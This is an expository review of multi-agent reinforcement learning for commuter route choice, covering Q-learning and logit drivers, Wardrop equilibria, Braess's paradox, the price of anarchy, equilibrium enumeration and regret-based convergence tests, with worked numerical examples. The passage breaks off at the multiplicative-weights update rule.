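# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for route choice: learning dynamics, reward design and equilibria in shared road networks

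## Route choice as a repeated game among learning drivers

Commuters who drive across the same town choose a route each morning and find out on arrival how long it took. The time depends on the road and on how many other people chose it. If the main road was slow on Monday, some drivers avoid it on Tuesday, so it may well be quick that day. Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which players share a set of resources and each resource gets worse for its users as more players use it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents, usually computer programs, that learn by trial and error in the same environment. In work on route choice, each agent represents one driver or vehicle. Researchers want to know whether the agents' choices stabilize, how traffic is then split between routes, and what changes when agents have goals other than minimizing their own travel time.

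These studies model the road network as junctions joined by one-way links. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) sets out the standard model, in which each link has a congestion cost function that gives the travel time for any amount of traffic. The travel time never falls as traffic grows. Each driver has an origin, a destination and a short list of routes between them. The list is short because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on 29 real road networks, computes four routes per driver and keeps them fixed. Larger studies such as *URB* replace the cost functions with a traffic simulator that moves individual cars. In each episode, which is one simulated day, every driver picks a route before leaving, drives it to the end, and learns the travel time.

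The smallest useful network has one origin, one destination and two routes. Suppose 100 drivers leave every morning. The main road takes 10 + 0.2x minutes when x drivers use it, so it takes 16 minutes with 30 drivers, 22 with 60 and 24 with 70. The bypass takes 22 minutes however many drivers use it.

### How one driver learns

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, gives each driver a small table with one entry per route. The entry Q(a) is the driver's current estimate of the reward for route a. The reward r is minus the travel time, so −18 is better than −22. After a trip on route a the driver changes that entry and no other:

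Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The term in brackets is the difference between what the driver got and what the driver expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference goes into the new estimate. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) use this one-step form in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*. General Q-learning adds a term for the value of the situation that the action leads to, but a driver who makes one choice a day from the same list has no later situation to plan for. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) keep the extra term in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*. Once the estimates settle, it lowers all of a driver's estimates by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

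Take a driver with α = 0.5 who starts with Q(main) = −18 and Q(bypass) = −22, and who always picks the better entry.

| Day | Route taken | Drivers on main road | Travel time (min) | New estimate for the route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | main | 65 | 23 | −18 + 0.5(−23 + 18) = −20.5 |
| 2 | main | 70 | 24 | −20.5 + 0.5(−24 + 20.5) = −22.25 |
| 3 | bypass | 60 | 22 | −22 + 0.5(−22 + 22) = −22 |

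After two slow mornings, the driver's estimate for the main road is a quarter of a minute worse than the one for the bypass, so the driver changes route. The third update changes nothing, because the bypass took exactly as long as expected. The driver is now stuck on the bypass. Even if the main road dropped to 16 minutes, its estimate would stay at −22.25, because only a trip on the main road can correct it. With α = 0.1, the same two mornings would have moved the estimate only to −18.5 and then −19.05, and the driver would have stayed on the main road.

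The usual remedy is to make the driver occasionally choose at random. Under the ε-greedy rule, the driver picks a route uniformly at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the route with the best estimate. With two routes and an exploration rate of 0.01, the driver takes the other route with probability 0.005, or once in 200 days on average, because half of the random picks land on the favourite. If that trip takes 16 minutes, the estimate for the main road rises from −22.25 to −19.125 and the driver goes back to it. Among all 100 drivers, an average of one per day picks at random, and on about 37% of days nobody does.

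Exploration and the learning rate, α, together determine how quickly a driver's estimate of a route's travel time adjusts to a change. Carissimo and colleagues describe the estimate as an exponential moving average, which needs about 1/α updates to follow a change. With α = 0.1, ten updates close 65% of the gap between an old travel time and a new one. Each update requires a trip on that route, so a driver who tries it once every 200 daily episodes needs about 2,000 episodes to make ten updates.

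### The usual model of a human driver

Transport researchers had a model of learning commuters long before they borrowed Q-learning. It has two parts, and Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, give a typical version. The driver keeps an expected travel time T(a) for every route and, after a trip of t minutes, averages the new time into the old expectation:

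T(a) ← (1 − α)T(a) + αt

A logit rule then turns the expectations into probabilities. The driver takes route a with probability

P(a) = exp(−θT(a)) / Σ exp(−θT(b)),

where the sum runs over all routes b on the list and θ measures how sensitive the driver is to time. When θ is near zero the choice is essentially random. As θ grows, according to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), the fastest route gets a higher and higher probability.

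The averaging step is the Q-learning update with the sign reversed. The Q-learning update, Q + α(r − Q), expands to (1 − α)Q + αr, and substituting Q = −T and r = −t turns it into the averaging rule, in which T becomes (1 − α)T + αt. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) traces reinforcement models of behaviour to Bush and Mosteller, who proposed in 1955 that an action becomes more probable after a good outcome, to reproduce the results of experiments on animals and people. Horowitz introduced the weighted average of past travel times to traffic modelling in 1984.

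The choice rules differ more than they appear to. An ε-greedy driver picks the slower route at the same rate whether it takes ten seconds longer or half an hour longer, while a logit driver picks it often when the travel times are close and seldom when they are far apart. With ε = 0.01, the earlier driver who expects 22.25 minutes on the main road and 22 on the bypass takes the main road on 0.5% of days. A logit driver with the same expectations and θ = 0.39 takes it on 48% of days, and the gap would have to grow to five minutes for that share to fall to about 12%.

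The value 0.39 comes from *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, in which Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) fitted the averaging-plus-logit model to commuters' evening trips in Ann Arbor, Michigan, over 66 weekdays in spring 2022. They used three origin–destination pairs with clearly distinct routes and estimated a learning rate of 0.024, at which an old expectation takes about 29 days to lose half its weight. The sample is small (at most ten commuters a day on the pair they describe in detail), and the model assumes that drivers learn the times on all routes each day, even those they did not take. A good fit also does not show that people learn by averaging, because the model predicted choices reasonably well in artificial data that Wu and colleagues generated from a different behavioural rule, in which drivers gradually swap from slower to faster routes.

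Simulations often simplify the model further. In the URB benchmark, Akman and colleagues have simulated humans update their expected travel times with weights of 0.8 on the old expectation and 0.2 on the new trip, and always take the route with the lowest expected time. They use these settings because many of the richer ones gave unstable results. The simulated humans are Q-learners with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.

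### Where the traffic could settle

Wardrop's 1952 paper *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide over alternative routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. Transport researchers call this state the user equilibrium, because no driver can shorten their trip if only they switch routes. In the two-route example, the user equilibrium has 60 drivers on the main road. Every trip takes 22 minutes, and a driver who switched from the bypass to the main road would need 22.2.

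The system optimum meets Wardrop's second criterion, that average travel time is as small as possible. For a fixed number of drivers, this also minimizes total travel time. The total in the example is x(10 + 0.2x) + 22(100 − x), which is lowest at x = 30. Thirty drivers then need 16 minutes and seventy need 22, for a total of 2,020 minutes, compared with 2,200 at the user equilibrium. Nobody is worse off than at the user equilibrium, but drivers who consider only their own travel time would not keep to this split. A bypass driver who switches saves 5.8 minutes but adds 0.2 minutes to each of thirty other trips, six minutes in all.

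The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum, here 2,200 / 2,020, or about 1.09. The definition specifies the worst equilibrium because a game with individual drivers can have several. With 59 drivers on the main road, nobody gains by switching either, and the total is 2,188.2 minutes. Correa and Stier-Moses avoid this by treating traffic as a fluid in which a single driver has no measurable effect, an approximation that improves as the number of drivers grows. They also give a short proof that the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3 on any network when travel times rise linearly with traffic. There is no such limit when travel times can rise more steeply.

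Wardrop thought the first criterion "quite a likely one in practice" because traffic would tend to settle where no driver could gain by changing route. That is an assumption about behaviour, since the definition of user equilibrium doesn't specify how drivers reach it. If drivers choose by the logit rule, the natural resting point is instead the stochastic user equilibrium. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a state in which no driver believes that switching would help. With θ = 0.39, the example balances at about 57 drivers on the main road, which is then 0.7 minutes faster than the bypass. Some drivers keep taking the slower road because they barely notice a gap of that size.

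That balance holds only on average. If each of 100 drivers independently takes the main road with probability 0.57, the daily number on that road has a standard deviation of about five, and the travel time has one of about a minute. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (Qi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) draws on experiments in which 312 paid participants, in groups of 16 or 24, chose routes for 75 to 110 rounds and saw full results after each one. The traffic flows also kept oscillating without settling. A model in which participants choose independently and at random, with some reluctance to leave their last route, reproduced the oscillations.

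### Many learners at once

In independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If a hundred drivers on the two-route network learn this way with Q-learning, each keeps its own table, with no entries for what the others are doing. The other drivers' choices affect its learning only through the travel times it experiences. In centralised training, agents share information while they learn and afterwards act on their own observations. For instance, a fleet operator might train its cars on a server that records every trip in the fleet, then let each car choose a route based on its departure time and the traffic it can observe.

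When many drivers learn independently, the value of a route keeps changing because the other drivers keep changing their choices. The main road is worth −16 when 30 people use it and −24 when 70 do, although the road itself is the same. Each driver's estimate therefore averages over traffic conditions that no longer hold. This non-stationarity removes the usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the best action, because the guarantee assumes an environment with fixed rules. Centralised training helps, as Akman and colleagues note, but independent learning needs less computing power and extends more easily to large populations. Many experiments also reduce non-stationarity by letting the simulated humans learn first, then holding their behaviour constant while only the vehicles continue to learn.

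### People, navigation services or vehicles

The same hundred tables can represent quite different things. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, criticized research on multi-agent learning for conflating several distinct agendas. Route choice is a good example of why they should be separated.

Michailidis and colleagues state that they use Q-learning to describe commuters, not to optimise anything. The learning rate therefore has to be measured in people, and the measurements so far leave it largely uncertain. The URB value of 0.2 is about eight times the Ann Arbor estimate, although this need not be a fault in URB, where the value is meant to give a stable baseline. Wu and colleagues compared people with reinforcement-learning agents in a laboratory route game and could not tell which group learned faster, nor conclude that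 the two were practically the same.

Engineers choose an autonomous vehicle's learning rate and reward. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates human drivers with behavioural models and autonomous vehicles as learning agents with a predefined objective. That objective can include other people's travel times, which an engineer cannot make a commuter consider. The trained vehicles are judged by how they perform in traffic, so they don't need to learn as real drivers do, whether or not that means averaging past trips. How real drivers learn still matters for modelling the simulated people the vehicles train among.

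Navigation services fit neither description well. Michailidis and colleagues expect these services to adopt learning systems that adapt in real time, and argue that the same framework covers them. But one service may advise thousands of drivers from a single set of estimates, so a hundred of its users are closer to one learner with a hundred cars than to a hundred independent learners. Some users will also ignore the advice.

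## Working out the equilibria before training

Suppose a hundred Q-learners finish training with an average travel cost of 1.9. How good that is depends on the same drivers' average cost at the user equilibrium and at the system optimum. Neither depends on the learning algorithm, so an experimenter can calculate both before training.

### The Braess network

Carissimo and colleagues train their drivers on the Braess network, named after Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. Two of its roads are narrow, and driving on one costs x, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. Two are wide and cost 1 regardless of traffic. The up route takes a narrow road and then a wide one, while the down route takes a wide road and then a narrow one. A link in the middle, which costs nothing, lets drivers on the cross route use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. With n drivers, of whom f(up),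 f(cross) and f(down) choose each route, the costs are:

| Route | Cost per driver |
|---|---|
| up | 1 + (f(up) + f(cross)) / n |
| cross | (f(up) + 2f(cross) + f(down)) / n |
| down | 1 + (f(down) + f(cross)) / n |

If everyone takes cross, the travel time is 1 on each narrow road and 2 for every driver's whole trip. If half take up and half take down, each narrow road carries half the drivers and every trip takes 1.5, the lowest possible average. Dividing 2 by 1.5 gives a price of anarchy of 4/3.

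Selfish drivers leave the even split and switch to cross. Each of the n drivers takes one of the three routes, so the cost of cross simplifies to 1 + f(cross)/n, which is never more than the cost of up or down. Without the middle link, the even split would be the user equilibrium. Adding the zero-cost middle link therefore raises everyone's equilibrium cost by a third, a result known as Braess's paradox.

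An example with four drivers is small enough to show this move by move. One driver switches to the cross route between each row of the table and the next. The last column gives the potential, which the next part explains.

| Drivers on up / cross / down | Cost on up | Cost on cross | Cost on down | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 / 2 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 / 1 / 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 5.25 |
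| 1 / 2 / 1 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0 / 3 / 1 | – | 1.75 | 2 | 7.25 | 5 |
| 0 / 4 / 0 | – | 2 | – | 8 | 5 |

The driver who leaves the even split cuts their travel time from 1.5 to 1.25, but both drivers on down now take 1.75 because they share their narrow road with the newcomer. One of them switches to cross and takes 1.5. After that, nobody can shorten their trip by switching. The driver still on up takes 1.75 and would take the same on cross. The last two moves in the table save no time for the drivers who make them, yet they raise the total travel time from 6.5 to 8.

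The last three rows are therefore all user equilibria. Carissimo and colleagues write that congestion games in general have a unique pure equilibrium, in which each driver always takes the same route rather than randomizing. They cite Milchtaich's *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (1996), which proves only that at least one pure equilibrium exists and gives an example of a two-player game with two. Each player in Milchtaich's model also chooses a single resource, whereas the up and cross routes share a road.

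For any number of drivers on the Braess network, a joint choice is an equilibrium if at most one driver is on up and at most one is on down. A lone driver who moves from all-cross to up still pays 2, and everyone else saves 1/n. With 100 drivers this makes 10,101 equilibria, but their average costs all lie between 1.98 and 2, so the comparison with 1.5 hardly changes. The difference does matter to a convergence test that demands all 100 drivers on cross, because such a test would reject a run that had ended in an equilibrium with 98. All-cross is the only equilibrium when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, as in the version analysed by Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*

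These numbers can also differ between networks with the same name. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment*, use a Braess network with six cars and different link costs. At equilibrium, two cars take each of the three routes, and every trip takes 92 minutes. If three cars take each of the outer routes instead, every trip takes 83 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 1.11.

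### Why a pure equilibrium exists

In route choice, the shared resources of a congestion game are the links, and each player pays the sum of the costs of the links on the chosen route. The cost of a link depends only on how many players use it, not on who they are. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal defined a function of the players' joint choice for every game of this kind:

Φ = Σ [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(m)]

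The outer sum runs over the links, m is the number of drivers on a link, and c(k) is the cost of that link when k drivers use it. Rosenthal's potential Φ is the sum of the drivers' costs if they entered each link one after another and each incurred only the link's cost at the moment of entry. It is usually less than the total travel cost, because it leaves out the delay that later drivers cause to earlier ones.

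When one driver changes route, each link the driver leaves loses its last term, c(m), which was the driver's cost there. Each link the driver joins gains a term, c(m + 1), which is the driver's new cost there. Links common to both routes stay the same, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the driver's own cost. In the four-driver table, the potential falls from 5.5 to 5.25 when the first driver saves 0.25, and stays at 5 during the two moves that save nothing.

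There are finitely many joint choices, so at least one has the lowest potential. It is a pure equilibrium, because any switch that benefited a driver would lower the potential further. Drivers who switch one at a time, and only when they gain, must eventually stop, since each switch lowers the potential. If they all switch at once, they may never stop. Suppose all 100 drivers in the earlier two-route example start on the main road, which then takes 30 minutes, and all move to the 22-minute bypass the next day. They will then all have reason to switch back to the empty main road.

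With x drivers on the main road, the potential in that example is 2,200 − 11.9x + 0.1x². Its minimum is 1,846, at both x = 59 and x = 60, the two equilibria found earlier. Total travel time, which a city would want to minimize, is lowest at x = 30. Drivers who each reduce their own time therefore lower the potential, but not necessarily the total travel time.

*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) explains how the finite game differs from the version with continuous traffic. With individual drivers, the pure equilibria are the local minima of the potential, meaning the joint route choices where no single driver can lower the potential by switching. There can be several, with different total travel times. With continuous traffic, an integral replaces the inner sum in the potential, and every equilibrium is a global minimum. Roughgarden and Tardos show that all equilibria then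 have the same total travel time if each link's travel time depends only on its own traffic, varies continuously and never falls as traffic grows.

Differences between drivers can weaken these results. In Milchtaich's model, each player uses only one resource, and players can value the resources differently. A pure equilibrium still exists, but players who switch one at a time can keep cycling through the same choices if they move in certain orders. If players also differ in how much they slow others down, as trucks and cars do, a game with three or more resources may have no pure equilibrium.

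### How bad an equilibrium can be

The Braess network reaches the 4/3 limit. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this limit for link travel times of the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on the link and a and b are nonnegative, and for drivers who are each a negligible part of the traffic.

The proof compares the equilibrium with a copy that has half as much traffic on every link. Let C be the total travel time at the equilibrium. An extra driver on a link with traffic x spends ax + b there and adds ax to the other drivers' time, so the total travel time rises by 2ax + b. At the system optimum, this marginal amount, summed along a route, is the same on every route in use. In the half-traffic copy it equals 2a(x/2) + b, or ax + b, which is the link's travel time at the original equilibrium. Those times were equal on all used routes, so the copy is the best possible assignment for half the drivers.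 Its total travel time is at least C/4, because there are half as many drivers and each link takes at least half as long as before. Each driver in the other half then adds at least the marginal amount, even if the drivers already there change routes, so together they add at least C/2. The total travel time for any assignment of the full traffic is therefore at least 3C/4.

Steeper cost functions allow worse equilibria. Transport planners often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. For costs of the form ax⁴ + b, an extension of the proof by Roughgarden and Tardos gives a limit of about 2.15.

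The condition that each driver be negligible matters for experiments with only a few agents. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved that with individual drivers of equal size and linear costs, the worst possible ratio of total travel time at a pure equilibrium to the minimum possible is exactly 2.5. Four drivers are enough to reach this ratio on a network with three junctions, A, B and C. The roads A→B, A→C, B→C and C→B each take one minute per car on them, and the roads back to A take no time. One driver makes each of the trips A→B, A→C, B→C and C→B. If all four drive directly, each takes one minute, and the total is four. If each detours through the third junction, two take three minutes and two take two, and the total is ten. The detours are an equilibrium because no driver can shorten their trip by switching to the direct road alone.

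These limits describe the worst network of each kind, and most networks are better. The two-route example has linear costs and a price of anarchy of only 1.09. A learning experiment therefore needs the ratio for its own network and number of drivers.

### Two equilibria at a yield sign

Traffic simulators can produce games that Rosenthal's potential does not cover. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) built the two-route yield network, where 22 drivers choose between a short route that must give way at a junction and a longer one that has priority. They ran it in the traffic simulator SUMO, with settings where the same choices always produce the same travel times.

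When all 22 drivers take the short route, the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. No traffic on the priority road holds them up, and a driver who switched would travel further. When all 22 take the long route, the average is 65.9 seconds. A driver who switched to the short route would have to wait at the yield sign for the others to pass. Both states are therefore user equilibria, and the first is also the system optimum. One sentence in the paper calls the long route the optimum, but the paper's travel times contradict this. Dividing 65.9 by 53.1 gives a price of anarchy of about 1.24.

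The second equilibrium depends on the fixed routes that Psarou and colleagues gave the first two drivers to stabilize the start of each day. Without fixed routes, the earliest driver might reach the yield sign before any priority traffic and gain by taking the short route.

The yield sign creates the second equilibrium because cars on the long route slow down cars on the short one. On two separate roads whose times depend only on their own traffic, everyone taking the first road and everyone taking the second could not both be equilibria unless traffic made no difference to the times. For the first to be an equilibrium, the first road with every car on it must be no slower than the second with a single car. For the second, the same must hold with the roads swapped.

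*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) shows that this effect is uneven on the same network. The experiment removed one vehicle at a time and recorded how the other travel times changed. In one joint choice, a vehicle on the long route delayed a vehicle on the short route by 9.6 seconds, although it had departed later, while the vehicle on the short route delayed the other by only 1.2 seconds. In a congestion game these two delays would be equal, because two drivers who share a link each add the same amount to the other's time there. The existence proof therefore doesn't apply to this network, and the experimenter has to check for equilibria directly.

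The later study found its equilibria by enumeration. All 22 drivers began as simulated humans and settled on the short route. Ten then became learning vehicles, while the other twelve stayed on the short route throughout. With two routes each, the ten vehicles had 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint choices. Psarou and colleagues checked whether any vehicle in each joint choice could do better by switching while the rest kept their routes. When each vehicle's reward depended only on its own travel time, the only joint choice that passed this test was all ten on the short route.

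The 65.9-second equilibrium no longer exists because it needs all 22 drivers on the long route, and the twelve humans can no longer take it. Even if all ten learners take the long route, a learner who leaves it has to give way to at most nine cars instead of 21, so switching is probably worthwhile for at least one of them. If the twelve humans had been fixed on the long route instead, it would still be an equilibrium for all ten learners to take that route too.

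Fixing some drivers' routes changes the game and can change its equilibria. It can also create new equilibria in which a fixed driver would like to switch but isn't allowed to, although the enumeration found none here. Training results on this network need to be compared with the equilibria of the game the learners play, which includes the routes of the drivers who don't learn.

If the simulator is deterministic, enumeration needs only 1,024 simulations, one for each joint choice. Each joint choice has ten possible single switches to check, but every switch leads to another of the 1,024, so no extra simulations are needed. With random traffic, each joint choice needs several simulations, and the test has to compare average travel times.

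### Networks too large to enumerate

If all 22 drivers were free to choose, the yield network would have about 4.2 million joint choices, and simulating them all at one second each would take 49 days. Far fewer cases are needed when drivers are interchangeable. A hundred drivers on the Braess network have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint choices, but costs depend only on how many drivers take each route, which leaves 5,151 cases. This shortcut fails on the yield network, where it matters who departs first.

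Enumerating every joint choice soon becomes infeasible on real road networks. The later study by Psarou and colleagues also used a network from the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where 111 drivers with three routes each have about 9 × 10⁵² joint choices. Just ten learners have 59,049 combinations.

When each link has a known cost function, traffic assignment algorithms can find the user equilibrium without listing the choices. They treat traffic as continuous and minimize the potential, which then has no local minima other than global ones. One of the simplest is the method of successive averages. At each step, it calculates the current travel times and finds the fastest route between each origin and destination. It then calculates the assignment that would result if everyone took these routes, and averages it into the current one with weight 1/i at step i.

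In the two-route example, the empty main road is faster than the bypass, so the first step puts all 100 drivers on it. The main road then takes 30 minutes, so the second step moves half of them to the bypass. The next three steps put 66.7, 50 and 60 drivers on the main road. At 60, both routes take 22 minutes, which is the equilibrium. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm uses the same fastest-route assignments but sets each step length to lower the potential as far as possible.

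Either algorithm also finds the system optimum if the experimenter replaces each link's travel time with its marginal travel time, which is the driver's own time plus the delay that driver causes others. For the main road, 10 + 0.2x becomes 10 + 0.4x, which equals the bypass's 22 minutes at x = 30. Tolls based on the delay caused to others can lead selfish drivers to the same optimum.

On most networks the algorithm only gets close to an equilibrium, and the relative gap measures how close. The gap is the percentage by which total travel time exceeds what it would be if each driver's trip took only as long as their fastest route currently does. With 50 drivers on the main road, the total is 2,100 minutes. If all 100 trips took the main road's current 20 minutes, the total would be 2,000, so the gap is 5%. Wang and colleagues treat a gap of 0.01% or less as close enough.

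The method of successive averages and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm were both applied to a test network with 13 junctions, 48 links and 1,700 travellers. After 10,000 steps of successive averages, total travel time was 57,052 minutes at the user equilibrium and 54,810 at the system optimum. The Frank–Wolfe results differed by less than four minutes. Perfect coordination could therefore save at most 3.9% of the equilibrium travel time on this network, so a learning experiment that reported a 10% saving would contain an error.

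Simulators such as SUMO don't provide the cost function that these algorithms take as input. An experimenter can still test whether the joint choice at the end of a training run is an equilibrium. The test moves one driver at a time to each alternative route, keeps everyone else's route fixed, and simulates the day again after each move. The joint choice is an equilibrium if nobody gains from switching. On Saint-Arnoult, this takes 222 simulations for all 111 drivers, or 20 for ten learners.

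Drivers in simulated traffic can often save a tiny amount of time by switching routes, so a tolerance is useful when testing for equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos define an approximate equilibrium as one in which no driver's current time is more than 1 + ε times the time they would need after switching. (This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate.) At the system optimum of the two-route example, a driver on the bypass needs 22 minutes and would need 16.2 on the main road. That state is an approximate equilibrium only if ε is at least about 0.36, so selfish learners would be unlikely to stay there.

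The deviation test doesn't show whether better equilibria exist. On the yield network with all 22 drivers on the long route, no free driver would gain by switching alone, although everyone could save almost 13 seconds on average by moving together. To look for other equilibria, an experimenter can start from several different joint choices, such as everyone on their shortest route or everyone on a random one, and let one driver at a time switch to a faster route until nobody gains. In a congestion game this search always ends at an equilibrium. In a simulator it may keep repeating the same joint choices without settling, and even if several searches end at the same equilibrium, they don't prove that it is unique.

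## Deciding what counts as convergence, and which learning rules have a guarantee

After working out the equilibria, an experimenter still has to decide whether a training run has reached one. Researchers use several tests of convergence, and a run can pass one and fail another. They may check whether drivers stop changing routes, whether drivers' choice probabilities stop changing, whether traffic averaged over many days approaches an equilibrium, or whether travel times level off.

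### Four meanings of convergence

The earlier two-route example is enough to distinguish them. It has 100 drivers, a main road that takes 10 + 0.2x minutes when x drivers use it, and a bypass that always takes 22 minutes. At the user equilibrium, 60 drivers take the main road. Each pattern in the table could continue indefinitely.

| Daily pattern | Choices fixed? | Probabilities fixed? | Average traffic at equilibrium? | Average travel time level? |
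|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 30 drivers always take the main road | yes | yes | no | yes, 20.2 min |
| Every driver takes the main road with probability 0.6 | no | yes | yes | no, varies by about 0.6 min |
| 100 drivers take the main road one day, 20 the next | no | no | yes | no, 30 and 20.4 min |
| 60 drivers take the main road one day, none the next | no | no | no | yes, 22 min |

The first pattern can arise among Q-learners who never explore, if an early jam leads 70 of them to keep choosing the bypass. This split happens to be the system optimum, so the run looks stable and efficient, but any one of the 70 could save 5.8 minutes by switching routes.

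In the third pattern, the main road carries 60 drivers and takes 22 minutes when averaged over days, the same as at equilibrium. But the average trip takes 25.2 minutes, because most trips on the main road happen on crowded days.

The fourth pattern is the easiest to miss. Every second day, all 100 drivers take the bypass, leaving the main road empty. Total travel time is the same with no drivers on the main road as with 60, so a plot of average travel time would be a flat line at the equilibrium value.

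A driver's choices can also look fixed while the probabilities behind them are still changing. If a driver's daily probability of taking the bypass has just risen to 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that the driver won't take it in the next hundred days.

### Regret and the equilibrium gap

Regret is a driver's average travel time minus the average time the best single route would have taken over the same days. In the third pattern, 80 drivers alternate between a 30-minute trip on the main road and a 22-minute trip on the bypass. They average 26 minutes and could have averaged 22 by always taking the bypass, so their regret is 4 minutes a day. In the fourth pattern, a driver who alternates could have averaged just 16.1 minutes by always taking the main road, so the regret is 5.9 minutes a day, even though average travel time never changes.

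A learning rule has no regret if this figure falls to zero or below as the days go by, whatever the other drivers do. Regret compares the driver's choices with one fixed route, so a driver can have no regret and still choose badly on many days.

The equilibrium gap is the most that any driver could save on a given day by switching alone. It is 5.8 minutes in the first pattern and zero with 59 or 60 drivers on the main road. *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010) averages the possible savings over all drivers instead of taking the largest, because learners have to try slow routes now and then. If one driver in a hundred tries a 60-minute detour when everyone else needs 22 minutes, the largest possible saving is 38 minutes but the average is 0.38 minutes. Both measures are worth reporting.

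Blum and colleagues also considered measuring how far traffic flows are from the equilibrium flows. They rejected this measure because, when travel times barely depend on traffic, half the drivers can be on the "wrong" road and lose almost no time.

Michailidis and colleagues introduced the Price of Learning, which divides the expected total travel time at some point during training by the total at the system optimum. It measures efficiency and can't show whether drivers have a reason to switch routes. In the first pattern it is 1, the best possible value, even though the equilibrium gap is 5.8 minutes. At the user equilibrium it is 1.09.

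To measure the gap in a simulation, the experimenter pauses learning, which keeps every driver's estimates fixed. With exploration switched off, the drivers' choices are usually fixed too, and the deviation test from the previous section gives the gap directly. If drivers choose at random, the experimenter has to simulate each alternative over many days and compare the average travel times. Suppose every driver takes the main road with probability 0.6, and on one day 65 of them do. Each of the 65 would have saved a minute on the bypass, but none could have known that before choosing. Averaged over many days, the main road takes 22.08 minutes for a driver who uses it, so the true gap is 0.08 minutes.

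Calculating regret requires travel times on routes that the driver did not take. If the travel-time functions are known, the experimenter can calculate these times from the recorded traffic, after adding the driver to the alternative route (which adds 0.2 minutes on the main road). In a simulator, each of these times requires rerunning that day, so it is more practical to use a random sample of days. Average regret over a whole run also includes the chaotic beginning. A driver with 4 minutes of regret on each of the first 1,000 days and none on the next 9,000 still has an average regret of 0.4 minutes at the end, so the average over the last thousand or so days is more informative.

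### What the theorems promise

Rosenthal's potential provides the simplest guarantee. If drivers switch routes one at a time, and only to save time, they eventually reach an equilibrium. In the example, starting with everyone on the main road, this takes 40 switches, of which the first saves its driver 8 minutes and the last saves 0.2 minutes. But each driver has to know how long the other route would take, and everyone else has to keep to their current route while one driver switches.

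No-regret learning allows all drivers to change routes at once. Blum and colleagues proved that the time-averaged traffic approaches a user equilibrium if all drivers have vanishing regret and each is a negligible part of the traffic. The proof is short when travel times are linear. A linear road's travel time at its average traffic equals its average travel time over the days. Total travel time at the average traffic is never more than the average total, because crowded days add more time than quiet days save (2,200 minutes against 2,520 in the third pattern). If regret is at most δ, the average total is at most δ per driver above the total for the best fixed routes. So at the average traffic, drivers spend at most δ more per driver than they would on the fastest routes.

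The average alone would be weak evidence, as the third pattern shows, so Blum and colleagues also proved that traffic is close to equilibrium on all but a small share of individual days. Their proof requires a limit on how steeply travel times rise, and they give an example of what goes wrong without one. The travel time on one road is 0 until it carries a third of the drivers, then jumps to 1. On a second road, the same jump happens at two thirds. Only an exact split keeps both travel times at 0. Learners instead overload one road on about half the days and the other on the rest, so each road has a travel time of 1 about half the time, and nobody would have done much better by always taking the same road. Regret is therefore near zero, even though every day at least a third of the drivers are stuck on a jammed road while the other road is clear.

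The bound on how long this takes is loose, so actual learning may be much faster. With full information about a handful of parallel roads, the bound, in days, grows with 1/δ², and the day-by-day result requires δ to shrink with the fourth power of the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 2⁸, or 256. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence in a run of a few thousand episodes.

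No-regret learning has a weaker guarantee when the number of drivers is finite. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) notes that no-regret learners in general reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint choices in which no driver would gain, on average, by committing to one route in advance. On particular days, a driver might still have done better on another route. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023) similarly notes that algorithms designed for a single player may not reach the equilibrium when every player in a congestion game runs one.

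#### Multiplicative weights with shrinking steps

Getting the traffic itself to settle takes a more specific rule. Under multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, each driver keeps a probability p(a) for every route. After each day the driver scales all of them according to that day's travel times t(a):

p(a) ← p(a) exp(−η t(a)) / Σ p(b) exp(−η t(b))

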